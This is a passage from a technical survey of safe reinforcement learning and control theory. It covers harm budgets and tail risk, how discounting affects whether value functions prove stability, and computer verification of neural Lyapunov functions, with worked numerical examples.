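Suppose the baseline drives at 0.5 m/s, the learner proposes 1.0 m/s, and each extra metre per second adds 0.4 to expected harm. The proposal adds 0.2, above the allowance of 0.03. The formula gives λ = (0.2 − 0.03)/0.16 ≈ 1.06, which lowers the speed to 0.575 m/s. At that speed the added harm is 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.03, exactly the allowance.

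This correction has the same form as the safety filters in the previous section. A barrier filter computes its limit from a model of the machine, whereas this correction uses a gradient from a network trained to predict harm.

### Where the proof becomes an approximation

The theorem assumes exact values of L at every state, but the neural versions estimate L with critics trained on samples. Errors in these estimates add up over an episode. If the new policy violates the true one-step condition by up to 0.05 at each step, summing the inequalities as before gives a bound of 5 + 30 × 0.05 = 6.5 for a 30-step episode, instead of 5. An error in the baseline's estimated harm also changes how much of the budget seems unused.

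Linearisation adds a second error, which is small only for actions close to the baseline's. Suppose the true expected harm in the driving example is 0.4v², where v is the speed. Its slope at 0.5 m/s is 0.4, as before. The corrected speed of 0.575 m/s then adds about 0.032 instead of the predicted 0.030. But with an allowance of 0.2, the linear test would accept the full 1.0 m/s, which adds 0.3, more than the allowance.

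The version that projects parameters also averages over states. With an allowance of 0.03 and 100 sampled states, an update that adds harm of 1 at two states and none at the other 98 passes, because the average is 0.02. A limit on the average can still support a claim about total harm, since the total is a sum over the states the robot visits. But the samples are states that the old policy visited, and the new policy may visit the two bad states more often.

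Chow and colleagues therefore claim only that the constraint is nearly satisfied. They suggest training against a budget somewhat below d₀ and, after an update that breaks the limit, making updates that only reduce harm. Neither precaution restores the theorem's guarantee, and in their simulated navigation task every algorithm ended training above the limit. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* identifies the open problem for Lyapunov methods as whether a certificate remains valid when networks approximate it and the robot meets situations unlike its training data.

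### What an average permits

Even an exact proof that expected harm stays within a budget doesn't show how that harm is distributed. In the grid world, with a budget of 5 and 200 steps per run, one policy could spend exactly five steps on obstacles in every run, while another spends none in 39 runs out of 40 and all 200 in the remaining one. The second policy's mean is also 200/40 = 5, so both meet the budget, and no theorem about expected harm can distinguish them. The average also doesn't show whether the same few people bear most of the harm.

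The budget also applies afresh to each episode. A learner that stays feasible throughout 10,000 training episodes may still spend 50,000 steps on obstacles.

Bounding expected harm also limits the probability of large total harm. By Markov's inequality, the probability that total harm reaches m is at most d₀/m. With a budget of 5, total harm can reach 200 in at most one run in 40, which is the rate for the erratic policy. A budget of 0.01 would ensure that at most one run in 100 touches any obstacle. For a single kind of accident, Chow and colleagues make expected harm equal the probability of ever having the accident. They add a flag to the state that records whether the accident has already happened, and count harm only the first time. The Lyapunov proof then bounds that probability directly.

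The flag works when all accidents are equally unacceptable. When the amount of harm matters, researchers measure the tail, meaning the worst runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the average harm in the worst tenth of runs, an example of conditional value at risk. They trained five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a harm budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. In the worst tenth of test episodes, average harm was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

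Most of these policies had also exceeded the budget on average, so their tails are weak evidence about the gap between the two measures. The clearest case is CPO on the simplest task, where mean harm was 19, under the budget of 25, but harm in the worst tenth averaged 139. CPO uses the same averaged condition as the parameter version of the Lyapunov method.

### Limits on single runs and single states

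Different constraints separate the steady policy from the erratic one to different degrees:

| Constraint | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm at most 5 | Met (5) | Met (5) |
| Harm above 5 in at most 5% of runs | Met (0%) | Met (2.5%) |
| Harm above 5 in at most 1% of runs | Met (0%) | Broken (2.5%) |
| Mean of the worst tenth at most 5 | Met (5) | Broken (50) |
| Harm at most 5 in every run | Met | Broken |
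| No obstacle at any step | Broken | Broken |

A chance constraint limits how often harm exceeds the budget but not by how much, so the erratic policy satisfies one with a 5% tolerance. The worst-tenth measure is sensitive to both. *SteinGate* (2026) generalises the idea by applying a function to each run's total harm before averaging. If the function squares the total, for example, the steady policy scores 25 and the erratic one 1,000.

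These constraints are harder to prove than a budget on the mean. Expected harm adds up step by step, so L can depend on the robot's present state alone. The chance of exceeding a limit also depends on how much harm the robot has already done. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, therefore add the remaining budget b to the state. Let q(x, b) be the probability of eventually overspending from state x with b left. It satisfies

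q(x, b) = E[q(x′, b − harm of this step)]

and equals 1 once the budget is negative. (The full version also tracks time, because it discounts harm.) Working backwards from the end of the episode gives the probability of overspending from the start. Lu and Yi round the budget down and each harm up, so that rounding errors fall on the safe side. If the transition probabilities are unknown, they estimate them from samples and assume the worst probabilities consistent with the data.

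With high probability, every policy that passes this test satisfies the original chance constraint, including a policy chosen after looking at the data. But the theorem requires a finite set of states, a small number of possible successors for each action, and a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, though solving it may be very slow. It also requires a lot of data. For a 25 by 25 grid with four moves, γ = 0.99 and a safety margin of one percentage point, the formula for the safety part alone gives 2.5 billion sampled transitions, before constant and logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can use substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

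An algorithm that tracks the remaining budget can also aim to keep harm within the limit in every run. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) traces this approach to Sauté RL, a 2022 method that changes the reward once the budget runs out. This strict requirement may be impossible to meet if bad luck alone can push harm over the limit. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it can also cause problems for dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation most of these algorithms rely on.

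Other researchers constrain individual steps. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that uses the remaining budget and time to limit the harm of the next action. This stops a policy from using up the budget at once, though it may also forbid a single very harmful step that would have been worth taking. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the budget and requires every state to be safe. Its Lagrangian method uses a network to set a separate penalty weight on violations at each state. The requirement resembles that of a barrier function, but a penalty learned in training does not block an unsafe action as a barrier filter does.

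A stricter constraint helps only if training can find a policy that meets it and still does the task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation among dense hazards, including a version of Sauté RL and a critic that predicts the tail of future harm. As the penalties grew, the robots almost stopped earning reward, yet on the most thoroughly tested task, harm in the worst tenth stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget.

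Results were better for walking and running robots with a speed limit. A learner that penalised the predicted tail kept the worst tenth within budget in every training run on three of four such tasks. On one of them, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, it averaged a reward of 2,868 with no violations in testing. A standard Lagrangian learner averaged 3,255, but its worst tenth averaged 597 against the budget of 25. In single-run comparisons, giving a Lagrangian learner a lower budget also produced safe tails.

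Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a robot can reliably finish an episode both safely and with high reward. The runner did so in every test episode, but on a navigation task that involved pressing buttons among hazards, only 7% of episodes were safe at all. The evidence for this is only correlational. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be the cause.

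## When a value function proves stability

Perkins and Barto's method requires an engineer to supply the Lyapunov function, and finding such a function is usually the hardest part of a stability proof. But reinforcement learning already produces a function of the state, the value function that the critic estimates. If this function decreases along every trajectory of the closed-loop system, training produces a stability certificate along with the policy. Whether it decreases depends largely on the discount factor γ.

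### Why discounting matters

Stability proofs usually work with costs instead of rewards. Let ℓ(x) be the cost of one step under the policy, zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and let J(x) be the total cost from state x onwards. Without discounting, the total is the cost of this step plus the total from the next state x′:

J(x) = ℓ(x) + J(x′)

The Bellman equation gives J(x′) = J(x) − ℓ(x), so the value function J falls at each step by exactly the stage cost ℓ(x), as Vernade and colleagues point out for the optimal policy. J is also zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so it is a Lyapunov function if it is finite and continuous.

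With discounting, the Bellman equation becomes J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(x′), and rearranging it gives

J(x′) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x)]/γ

With discounting, J falls only if J(x) < ℓ(x)/(1 − γ), where the right-hand side is the total discounted cost if the present cost ℓ(x) were repeated at every step forever. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) uses this condition to prove that the optimal policy makes the target asymptotically stable if J(x) ≤ Cℓ(x) at every state for some constant C below 1/(1 − γ). C must be below 100 at γ = 0.99 and below 2 at γ = 0.5.

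*Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) shows in continuous time that a similar condition works for systems with continual random disturbances. In these systems, J falls on average only while it is large, so the state keeps returning to a region around the target instead of settling at the target.

### An optimal policy that is unstable

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) works through a one-dimensional example from *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017). The next state is 2x + u, where x is the current state and u is the control input, so the state doubles at every step if u is zero. Each step has a cost of x² + u².

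The optimal cost has the form J(x) = Px². Substituting this into the Bellman equation and choosing the best action gives

γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0

P is the positive root, and the closed loop multiplies the state by F = 2/(1 + γP) at every step.

| Discount factor γ | P | Multiplier F | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.38 | Stable |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 0.72 | Stable |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | State never shrinks |
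| 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.38 | Unstable |

For the system x⁺ = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u², the optimal policy is stabilising only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.2, a state that starts at 1 exceeds 25 after ten steps. The total discounted cost is still finite, because each step's cost is 1.91 times the last but is weighted only a fifth as much. Cancelling the state at once with u = −2x would cost 5x², and so would never acting, since 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The optimal policy costs 2.24x² because it pushes back a little at every step, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

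A finite discounted cost is therefore no evidence of stability. But it has a practical use. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) notes that, with discounting, an algorithm can start from a policy that does not stabilise the system, as long as the policy's discounted cost is finite.

Satisfying the Bellman equation does not guarantee stability either. At γ = 0.5 the quadratic has a second root, P = −0.56, which gives a policy that multiplies the state by 2.78. That root is easy to reject here because a sum of positive costs can't be negative. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves for continuous-time linear problems that at most one solution gives a stable closed loop, and with heavy discounting there may be none.

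### How much the tests miss

In one dimension, Px² decreases whenever F is between −1 and 1. The value function in the example is therefore a valid Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3, and a test that certifies only part of this range is too conservative.

The classical test, which Long and colleagues take from Postoyan and colleagues, adds a quadratic term to J and solves a set of matrix inequalities. It doesn't require solving the discounted problem, so its bounds are cruder. It replaces J with the undiscounted cost, 4.24x², and because it must hold for any action, it counts only x² as the step cost. In this example the best added term shrinks to zero, so the test certifies stability only for γ > 4.24/5.24 = 0.809. The theorem of Gaitsgory and colleagues, applied with the exact J but still counting only x² for the step, lowers the threshold to 0.75. Counting the action's cost as well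 lowers it to the true value, 1/3.

Long and colleagues report that a two-step version of the matrix test reaches γ = 0.623, and that versions with more steps approach 1/3. Every γ above 0.623 does give a stable loop in this example, but the inequalities as printed do not prove it, apparently because of a sign error. They place no upper limit on one of the unknowns, and a large enough value would certify γ = 0.2, where the system is unstable.

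With more than one state variable, the value function J can fail to be a Lyapunov function even when the closed loop is stable. Gaitsgory and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the optimal policy is stable down to a γ of about 0.311. At γ = 0.334, J rises from some states even though the closed loop converges. Stability may also have more than one threshold in γ. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that settles without any control. When γ is almost zero, the optimal policy hardly acts and the system remains stable. Between 0.02 and 0.12 the policy destabilises the system, and above 0.12 it is stable again. An earlier test certifies this system only from γ = 0.97, and the paper's new test certifies it from 0.30.

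De Brusse and colleagues also give an exact test for linear systems. The optimal policy is stable if and only if adding some quadratic term, which may be negative in places, to the value function gives a Lyapunov function. To prove that such a term exists, they take any quadratic Lyapunov function for the loop and subtract the scaled value function from it. The value function is thus only a starting guess, and the added term may have to supply everything that makes the sum a Lyapunov function.

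A small change may be enough to stabilise an unstable optimal policy. In the same example, de Brusse and colleagues computed a nearby stabilising controller for each γ, and its discounted cost was within 0.1% of the optimum.

All these tests assume that the model is exact. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the value function computed from an approximate model to prove stability for the real system. The proof requires the model to be exact at the target and its error elsewhere to grow at most in proportion to the size of the state and action. Discounting makes it harder for J to fall, but it also reduces the effect of model errors on J, and in some cases it lets the proof tolerate larger errors.

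### Letting the function rise for a few steps

A generalised Lyapunov function has to fall only as a weighted average over several steps. It is still zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If x₁, …, x_M are the next M states after x, the decrease condition becomes

[σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)]/M < V(x)

The weights σ cannot be negative and must average at least 1, but they can differ from state to state.

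One example is a system that moves the state (a, b) to (2b, a/8), with V = a² + b². From (0, 1), the state goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 1/4), so V goes from 1 to 4 to 1/16. V is not an ordinary Lyapunov function, because it quadruples on the first step. But with M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average of the next two values is (0.4 × 4 + 1.6 × 1/16)/2 = 0.85, which is below the starting value of 1. The same weights work from every other nonzero state.

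The condition is enough for convergence because V must be lower than V(x) at one or more of the next M states. If V were at least V(x) at all of them, the weighted average would be too. Applying the condition again at a state where V is lower, and repeating this, gives a sequence of states along which V falls. By the argument from the ordinary theorem, V tends to zero along this sequence. Consecutive states in the sequence are at most M steps apart, so if the closed loop stretches distances by at most a fixed factor per step, the states in between must approach the target as well.

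With constant weights that average 1, a two-step certificate can even be converted into an ordinary one:

W(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(x₁)

In the example, W falls from 4.2 to 4.05 on the step where V quadruples. Using the relaxed condition therefore amounts to searching over more complicated Lyapunov functions that incorporate the closed-loop dynamics.

The relaxation weakens the safety guarantee because a path that starts in a sublevel set of V can now leave it for a while. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, V can rise to almost five times its starting value before it falls, so a sublevel set free of obstacles no longer rules out a collision. When Long and colleagues verify a certificate, they also require the next M states to stay inside a chosen box, so the system remains safe if every state in the box is safe.

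### Correcting the value functions of trained policies

Long and colleagues applied the idea to policies already trained with standard algorithms. They added a neural-network correction to each policy's learned value function to form V, and trained a second network to choose the weights for averaging V over future steps. Training penalised states where this average was not at least 2% below V's current value. Because the second network can put almost all the weight on one step, this mostly requires V to be 2% lower at some step within the horizon.

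One task was to swing up a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, with a horizon of 15 steps. The other was to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart, with a horizon of 20. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum policies from all three algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD-MPC). It held at all 1,000,000 test states for the cart-pole policies from SAC and TD-MPC. The cart-pole policy from PPO could not be certified as stable because it failed to stabilise the system from some starting states.

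These checks test only a sample of states, so they don't prove that the condition holds everywhere. Even after 10,000 passes in a row, it could still fail at up to about 0.03% of states, at 95% confidence. Long and colleagues also left out a ball around the target, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole, because learned policies often settle near the target instead of at it. The results don't cover behaviour inside the ball, so they cannot establish asymptotic stability even if the condition holds everywhere else.

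In a second set of experiments, Long and colleagues trained small policies and certificates together and proved the multi-step condition with a verifier, a program that checks a whole region of states instead of sampled ones. They fixed the weights in advance to keep the verification manageable. The table gives the volume of the certified part of the region of attraction.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Three-step region as share of box |
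|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 16% |
| Vehicle following a path | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 66% |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 4% |

The certified region more than doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about 10% for the other two systems. Each horizon had its own training run, so part of the gain could come from a better policy rather than the looser condition. Verification took longer with more steps. The policies had two or four layers of eight units. Long and colleagues say that formal verification of ordinary reinforcement learning policies, with learned weights and certificates, is still computationally challenging.

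### Rewards built from a control Lyapunov function

Instead of correcting a value function after training, a designer can choose the cost so that the optimal value function is bound to fall. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start with a control Lyapunov function V and define the cost of a step as

ℓ(x, u) = βV(x) + ρ max(0, V(x′) − (1 − λ)V(x))

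The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second penalizes failure to reduce V by the fraction λ. The constants β and ρ are positive. Unlike the descent rule of Perkins and Barto, this cost does not forbid any action, so V itself may sometimes rise.

The theorem requires V to lie between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|² for positive constants c₁ and c₂, and some controller must be able to reduce V by at least the fraction λ at every step. It also assumes that an optimal policy exists and that its cost J is finite and continuous.

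The proof compares the optimal policy with that controller, which never pays the second charge. Its total discounted cost is at most βV(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)), and the optimal cost J(x) cannot be higher. Every policy pays at least βV(x) on the present step, so ℓ is at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J(x). Putting this into the discounted Bellman equation gives

J(x′) ≤ (1 − λ)J(x)

J is therefore a Lyapunov function. From any start in some region around the target, the state after k steps satisfies

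|xₖ| ≤ √(c₂/[c₁(1 − γ(1 − λ))]) × (1 − λ)^(k/2) × |x₀|

With c₁ = c₂, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows the distance to triple at first, but puts it below 1.6% of its starting value after 100 steps.

The result holds for every γ between 0 and 1, whereas the policy for 2x + u needed γ above 1/3, because this objective does not penalise effort and the policy therefore gains nothing by postponing action. Rewards in real training usually do penalise effort, and they often level off far from the target. Olkin and colleagues cover this case with an extra condition. The smallest penalty per unit of V, divided by the largest with effort included, must exceed (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). With λ = 0.1, this threshold is 9% at γ = 0.99 and 53% at γ = 0.9, so heavier discounting leaves much less room for other penalties.

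The results above apply to the optimal policy, which training only approximates. Olkin and colleagues prove that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target if the learned action is within a fixed distance of the optimal one at every state and the closed loop is sufficiently regular. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the error. Gaitsgory and colleagues prove a similar result for policies whose cost is close to optimal. For 2x + u at γ = 0.9, their theorem applies if each choice of action is suboptimal by up to about 14% of J(x). Neither error is easy to measure, because the optimal policy and its cost are normally unknown.

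Olkin and colleagues used PPO to train a policy for a double integrator, the same kind of system as the braking car, and its paths stayed within the theoretical bound from all 2,000 sampled starting states. They also trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid, which moved from standing into a steady gait. The theorem does not cover the humanoid because walking is a repeating cycle rather than a single target state, and the robot's motion changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground. The analysis also leaves out the random actions that PPO uses in training and the limits on what a neural network can represent.

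## Neural Lyapunov functions checked by computer

Long and colleagues checked the decrease condition at sampled states, so it could still fail at others. Only a verifier could prove it over a whole region. Researchers who want such a proof usually train V and the policy together in a loop. They penalise violations of the condition, search for states that still violate it, retrain on those states, and stop when a verifier confirms that none remain.

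Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train and verify policies for two small systems. One is a pendulum with a half-metre rod, which the policy must hold upright. Its angle and angular speed can each range from −12 to 12, in radians and radians per second. The other is a vehicle that must follow a circular path, and its state is its distance from the path and its heading error. The equations of both systems are known, so the policies learn from the equations instead of from rewards. The verifier needs only the finished networks, so it can also check a policy trained by reward, as Mandal, Amir and colleagues did in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024).

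### Networks that are positive by construction

V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If N is an ordinary neural network, V(x) = N(x) − N(0) is zero at the target but may be negative elsewhere, so the verifier has to check its sign as well as the decrease condition. A small change makes that check unnecessary:

V(x) = ReLU(N(x) − N(0)) + ε|x|₁

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and |x|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state variables. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also try this formula with a convex network, whose bowl-shaped graph makes each sublevel set a single piece without dents.

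Their most successful pendulum design is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network. It uses a network G that can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits:

μ|x − y| ≤ |G(x) − G(y)| ≤ ν|x − y|

Setting V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|² then gives

½μ²|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²|x|²

With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, V lies between |x|²/8 and 2|x|², so the edge of a sublevel set is at most four times as far from the target in one direction as in another.

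### Training and the search for counterexamples

Joint training from random weights often fails. A random policy may make the pendulum unstable, and no V can fall along paths that run away from the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore train in three phases:

1. The policy learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for the linearised system.
2. V learns to fall along the paths of this policy.
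3. V and the policy train together, and a verifier checks the result.

In the last two phases, the penalty at each training state is

max(0, V(g(x)) − V(x) + m)

where g is the closed loop and m is a small margin. The penalty is zero once V falls by at least m at that state.

Every tenth pass, the program looks for new counterexamples by gradient ascent. It starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases V(g(x)) − V(x) fastest, pulling it back whenever it leaves the training region. States where the difference is positive violate the decrease condition, so the program adds them to the training data. This search finds rare failures much faster than random sampling, but it can get stuck on a local peak, so finding no counterexamples doesn't prove that none exist.

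After 500 passes, the verifier checks the two networks. If the check fails, the states the verifier returns stay in the training data for another round. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network passed in the first round in all five pendulum runs, while the ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average. All these networks are small, with 177 adjustable parameters in the policy and 321 to 342 in the networks for V.

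### How a verifier covers every state

A system with a single neuron is enough to show how verification works. Let the next state be ReLU(2x − 1), and let V(x) = |x|. For x between 0.2 and 0.8, the verifier must prove that the drop in V,

x − ReLU(2x − 1),

is positive. Interval arithmetic works out the range of each part separately. Here 2x − 1 lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.6. Subtracting the largest output from the smallest x gives a lower bound of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which proves nothing. The true drop is never below 0.2. The bound is so loose because it combines x = 0.2 with an output that occurs only at x = 0.8.

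Cutting the range into pieces fixes this:

| Range of x | Neuron's output | Lower bound on the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.05 |

All three bounds are positive, so V falls at every state between 0.2 and 0.8.

**Satisfiability solvers** search for a state that breaks the condition, and prove the condition if they can rule out every state. One of them, dReal, does this for nonlinear equations by dividing the region of states into pieces and discarding those that cannot contain a violation, much as in the table. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao built their 2019 method, Neural Lyapunov Control, around such a solver. These solvers can handle sines and products as well as networks, but they slow down sharply as networks get deeper. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami timed dReal on the easier task of proving that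 a pendulum's V is positive, in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026). dReal took 0.06 seconds for a network with two layers and 55 seconds for one with three. With four layers, it had not finished after an hour.

**Mixed-integer programming** treats each neuron as either on or off. When the neuron in the example is off, the drop is x, which is at least 0.2. When it is on, the drop is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is also at least 0.2. Each case is linear, so the solver finds the exact minimum without splitting the range. But 30 neurons that could each be on or off have more than a billion combinations. Solvers can discard most of these in bulk, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially with the number of such neurons.

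Hongkai Dai and colleagues used this approach in 2021 for systems whose dynamics were themselves neural networks. In 2023, Junlin Wu and colleagues extended it to dynamics given by other equations, which they enclosed between linear bounds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli follow the 2023 method. They divide the box into cells, enclose the dynamics in each cell, and compute an upper limit on V(g(x)) − V(x). If the limit is negative in every cell, the decrease condition holds. If a limit is positive, the condition may still hold, because the enclosure also contains next states that the real dynamics never produce. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network squares its outputs, which makes the optimisation problem quadratic and generally slower to solve.

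**Bound propagation** keeps track of how each quantity depends on x. If a neuron's input y lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, then

ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

In the example, ℓ = −0.6 and u = 0.6, so ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ (2x − 0.4)/2 = x − 0.2. The drop is therefore at least x − (x − 0.2) = 0.2, which is exact and needs no cuts. The verifier α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds like this one backwards through the policy, the dynamics and V. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. Where the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the box and bounds each half separately, a procedure called branch and bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

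In 2024, Lujie Yang and colleagues applied bound propagation to policies that observe the whole state and to policies that receive only partial measurements. Bound propagation accepts a wider range of functions than mixed-integer programming, but it may have to check many pieces of the state region. If time runs out before every piece passes, the result is inconclusive.

### The unchecked neighbourhood of the target

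No verifier of this kind can prove that V strictly decreases all the way to the target. In the one-neuron system, the drop in V equals x near zero, so it shrinks to zero at the target, and any valid lower bound on the drop over a piece containing the target is at most zero. Rounding errors also make tiny drops hard to confirm. Researchers therefore leave a small neighbourhood of the target unchecked.

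The size of this hole depends on the method. LyZNet and Fossil, two tools from 2024 that use dReal, leave out regions with radii of about 0.01 and 0.0001, respectively. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reduces the radius to 0.000001. Its V is a ReLU network, so it consists of flat pieces, each with a constant slope. The program lists the pieces and only has to bound the dynamics on each one, which gives tighter results close to the target.

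As with Long and colleagues' certificates, the check alone cannot prove asymptotic stability, because the pendulum could settle slightly off centre or rock back and forth forever inside the small region around the equilibrium that the check excludes. For most tasks, an error of a millionth of a radian is harmless.

The weaker claim that paths end up in a small set avoids the problem. In continuous time, Li and colleagues require V to fall at a rate of at least κV wherever V lies between two values c₁ and c₂. With a further condition that keeps paths inside the box, every path that starts with V at or below c₂ reaches the small set where V is at most c₁ and stays there. This takes no longer than ln(c₂/c₁)/κ, because V is at most c₂e^(−κt) until then. If c₂ is 100 times c₁ and κ is 0.1 per second, the limit is about 46 seconds.

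LyZNet combines the neural Lyapunov function with a quadratic one. The quadratic function often works very close to the target, so the two certificates can cover different parts of the region.

### Paths that leave the checked box

The state can leave the checked box even while V falls. Suppose each step of a system with state (a, b) turns the state counterclockwise by 45 degrees about the origin and shortens its distance from the origin by 10%. Then V = a² + b² falls from every state except the origin, but the corner (1, 1) of a box from −1 to 1 in each variable moves to (0, 1.27), outside the box.

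The remedy is to certify only a sublevel set that is small enough. Let X be the box without its edges, and let a larger box contain every state that the system can reach from X in one step. The ring between them consists of the states in the larger box that are not in X. Let c* be the lowest value of V on this ring, choose any positive c below c*, and define

R = {x in X : V(x) < c}

From any state in R, the next state lies in the larger box, and V there is no higher than before, so it is still below c. V is at least c* everywhere in the ring, and c* is more than c, so the next state cannot be in the ring. It must be in X, and therefore in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the path never leaves R. V falls at every step until the path reaches the target, so the path converges to the target by the argument for the ordinary Lyapunov theorem.

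In the rotating example, the lowest value of V on the ring is 1, at points such as (1, 0), so the proof certifies the disc of radius 1, which covers 79% of the box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli state the result for every state with V below c, inside the box or not. That version also requires V to stay above c beyond the larger box. To avoid this requirement, the definition of R here includes only states in X. If the verifier skipped a hole around the target, the proof also requires checking that a step from the hole lands in R.

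Li and colleagues use a less strict condition, which applies only to states with V below ρ. V can therefore rise in the corners of the box, as long as those corners lie outside the sublevel set.

Yarbrough and colleagues check the decrease condition throughout a chosen box and conclude that the system is stable there, but their theorem doesn't require paths to stay in the box. One of their test systems has two variables, a and b, that change at rates −a + ab and −b, and the box runs from −10 to 10 in each variable. From the state (9, 9), a grows at a rate of 72 and soon leaves the box. Paths in this system come back because b decays until a shrinks too, but the check inside the box doesn't prove that, and in another system such a path might never return.

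### Certified regions and how to enlarge them

Once the original box passes verification, Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge it without retraining. They verify a ring just outside the box, then another ring outside that, and so on until one fails or they reach a preset limit. They then recompute c* for the larger box. The table gives the average certified area over five runs. The original boxes had areas of 576 for the pendulum and 36 for path tracking.

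| Design of V | Pendulum | Pendulum, enlarged | Path tracking | Path tracking, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Fixed quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network, absolute-value term | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Convex network, squared term | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary network, absolute-value term | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

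The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network certified more than twice the area of any other design on the pendulum, partly because of its limits on V. Every state in the ring is at least 12 from the target, so V is at least 12²/8 = 18 there. V is at most 2 × 3² = 18 at any state within 3 of the target. The certified region must therefore include a disc of radius 3, even before training. Lowering ν to 1 doubles that radius to 6, and in the one pendulum run with this setting, the enlarged area reached 1,511.

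For path tracking, a quadratic function certified more than twice the enlarged area of the best neural network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest that the quadratic function generalises better outside the region used in training. It keeps the same shape at any distance, whereas training does little to determine a network's shape far from the training data. The pendulum task is also easier than it may appear, because the motor can deliver 6 newton-metres, about eight times gravity's greatest torque on the rod. Unlike Perkins and Barto's pendulum, this one never needs to build up energy over several swings.

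Zubov's equation offers a way to make V fit the region of attraction itself instead of a box. For a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x), it asks for a function W with W(0) = 0 and

∇W(x) · f(x) = −q(x)(1 − W(x))

where ∇W is the gradient of W, and q is a cost that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. For a suitable q, W rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. Take Tedrake's example, where f(x) = −x + x³ and the region of attraction runs from −1 to 1. With q(x) = 2x², the solution is W(x) = x², because

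2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²)

W reaches 1 at exactly −1 and 1.

A computer can also estimate the solution by simulation, because W(x) = 1 − e^(−Q(x)), where Q(x) is the total of q along the whole path from x. Q is an undiscounted value function, like those used to prove stability in the previous section. If the path from x never converges, the total is infinite and W(x) is 1. Researchers can simulate paths from many states and train V to match the values of W, which gives the sublevel sets of V roughly the shape of the true region.

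The fitted V is an approximation, so it still needs verification. Near the edge, 1 − W approaches zero and the decrease becomes too small to verify, so the certified region has to stop short of the edge. In Tedrake's example, stopping at W = 0.9 certifies the states between about −0.95 and 0.95. According to Ledesma Martin and Pauli, recent work that combines Zubov-based training with neural-network verification has produced less conservative certified regions.

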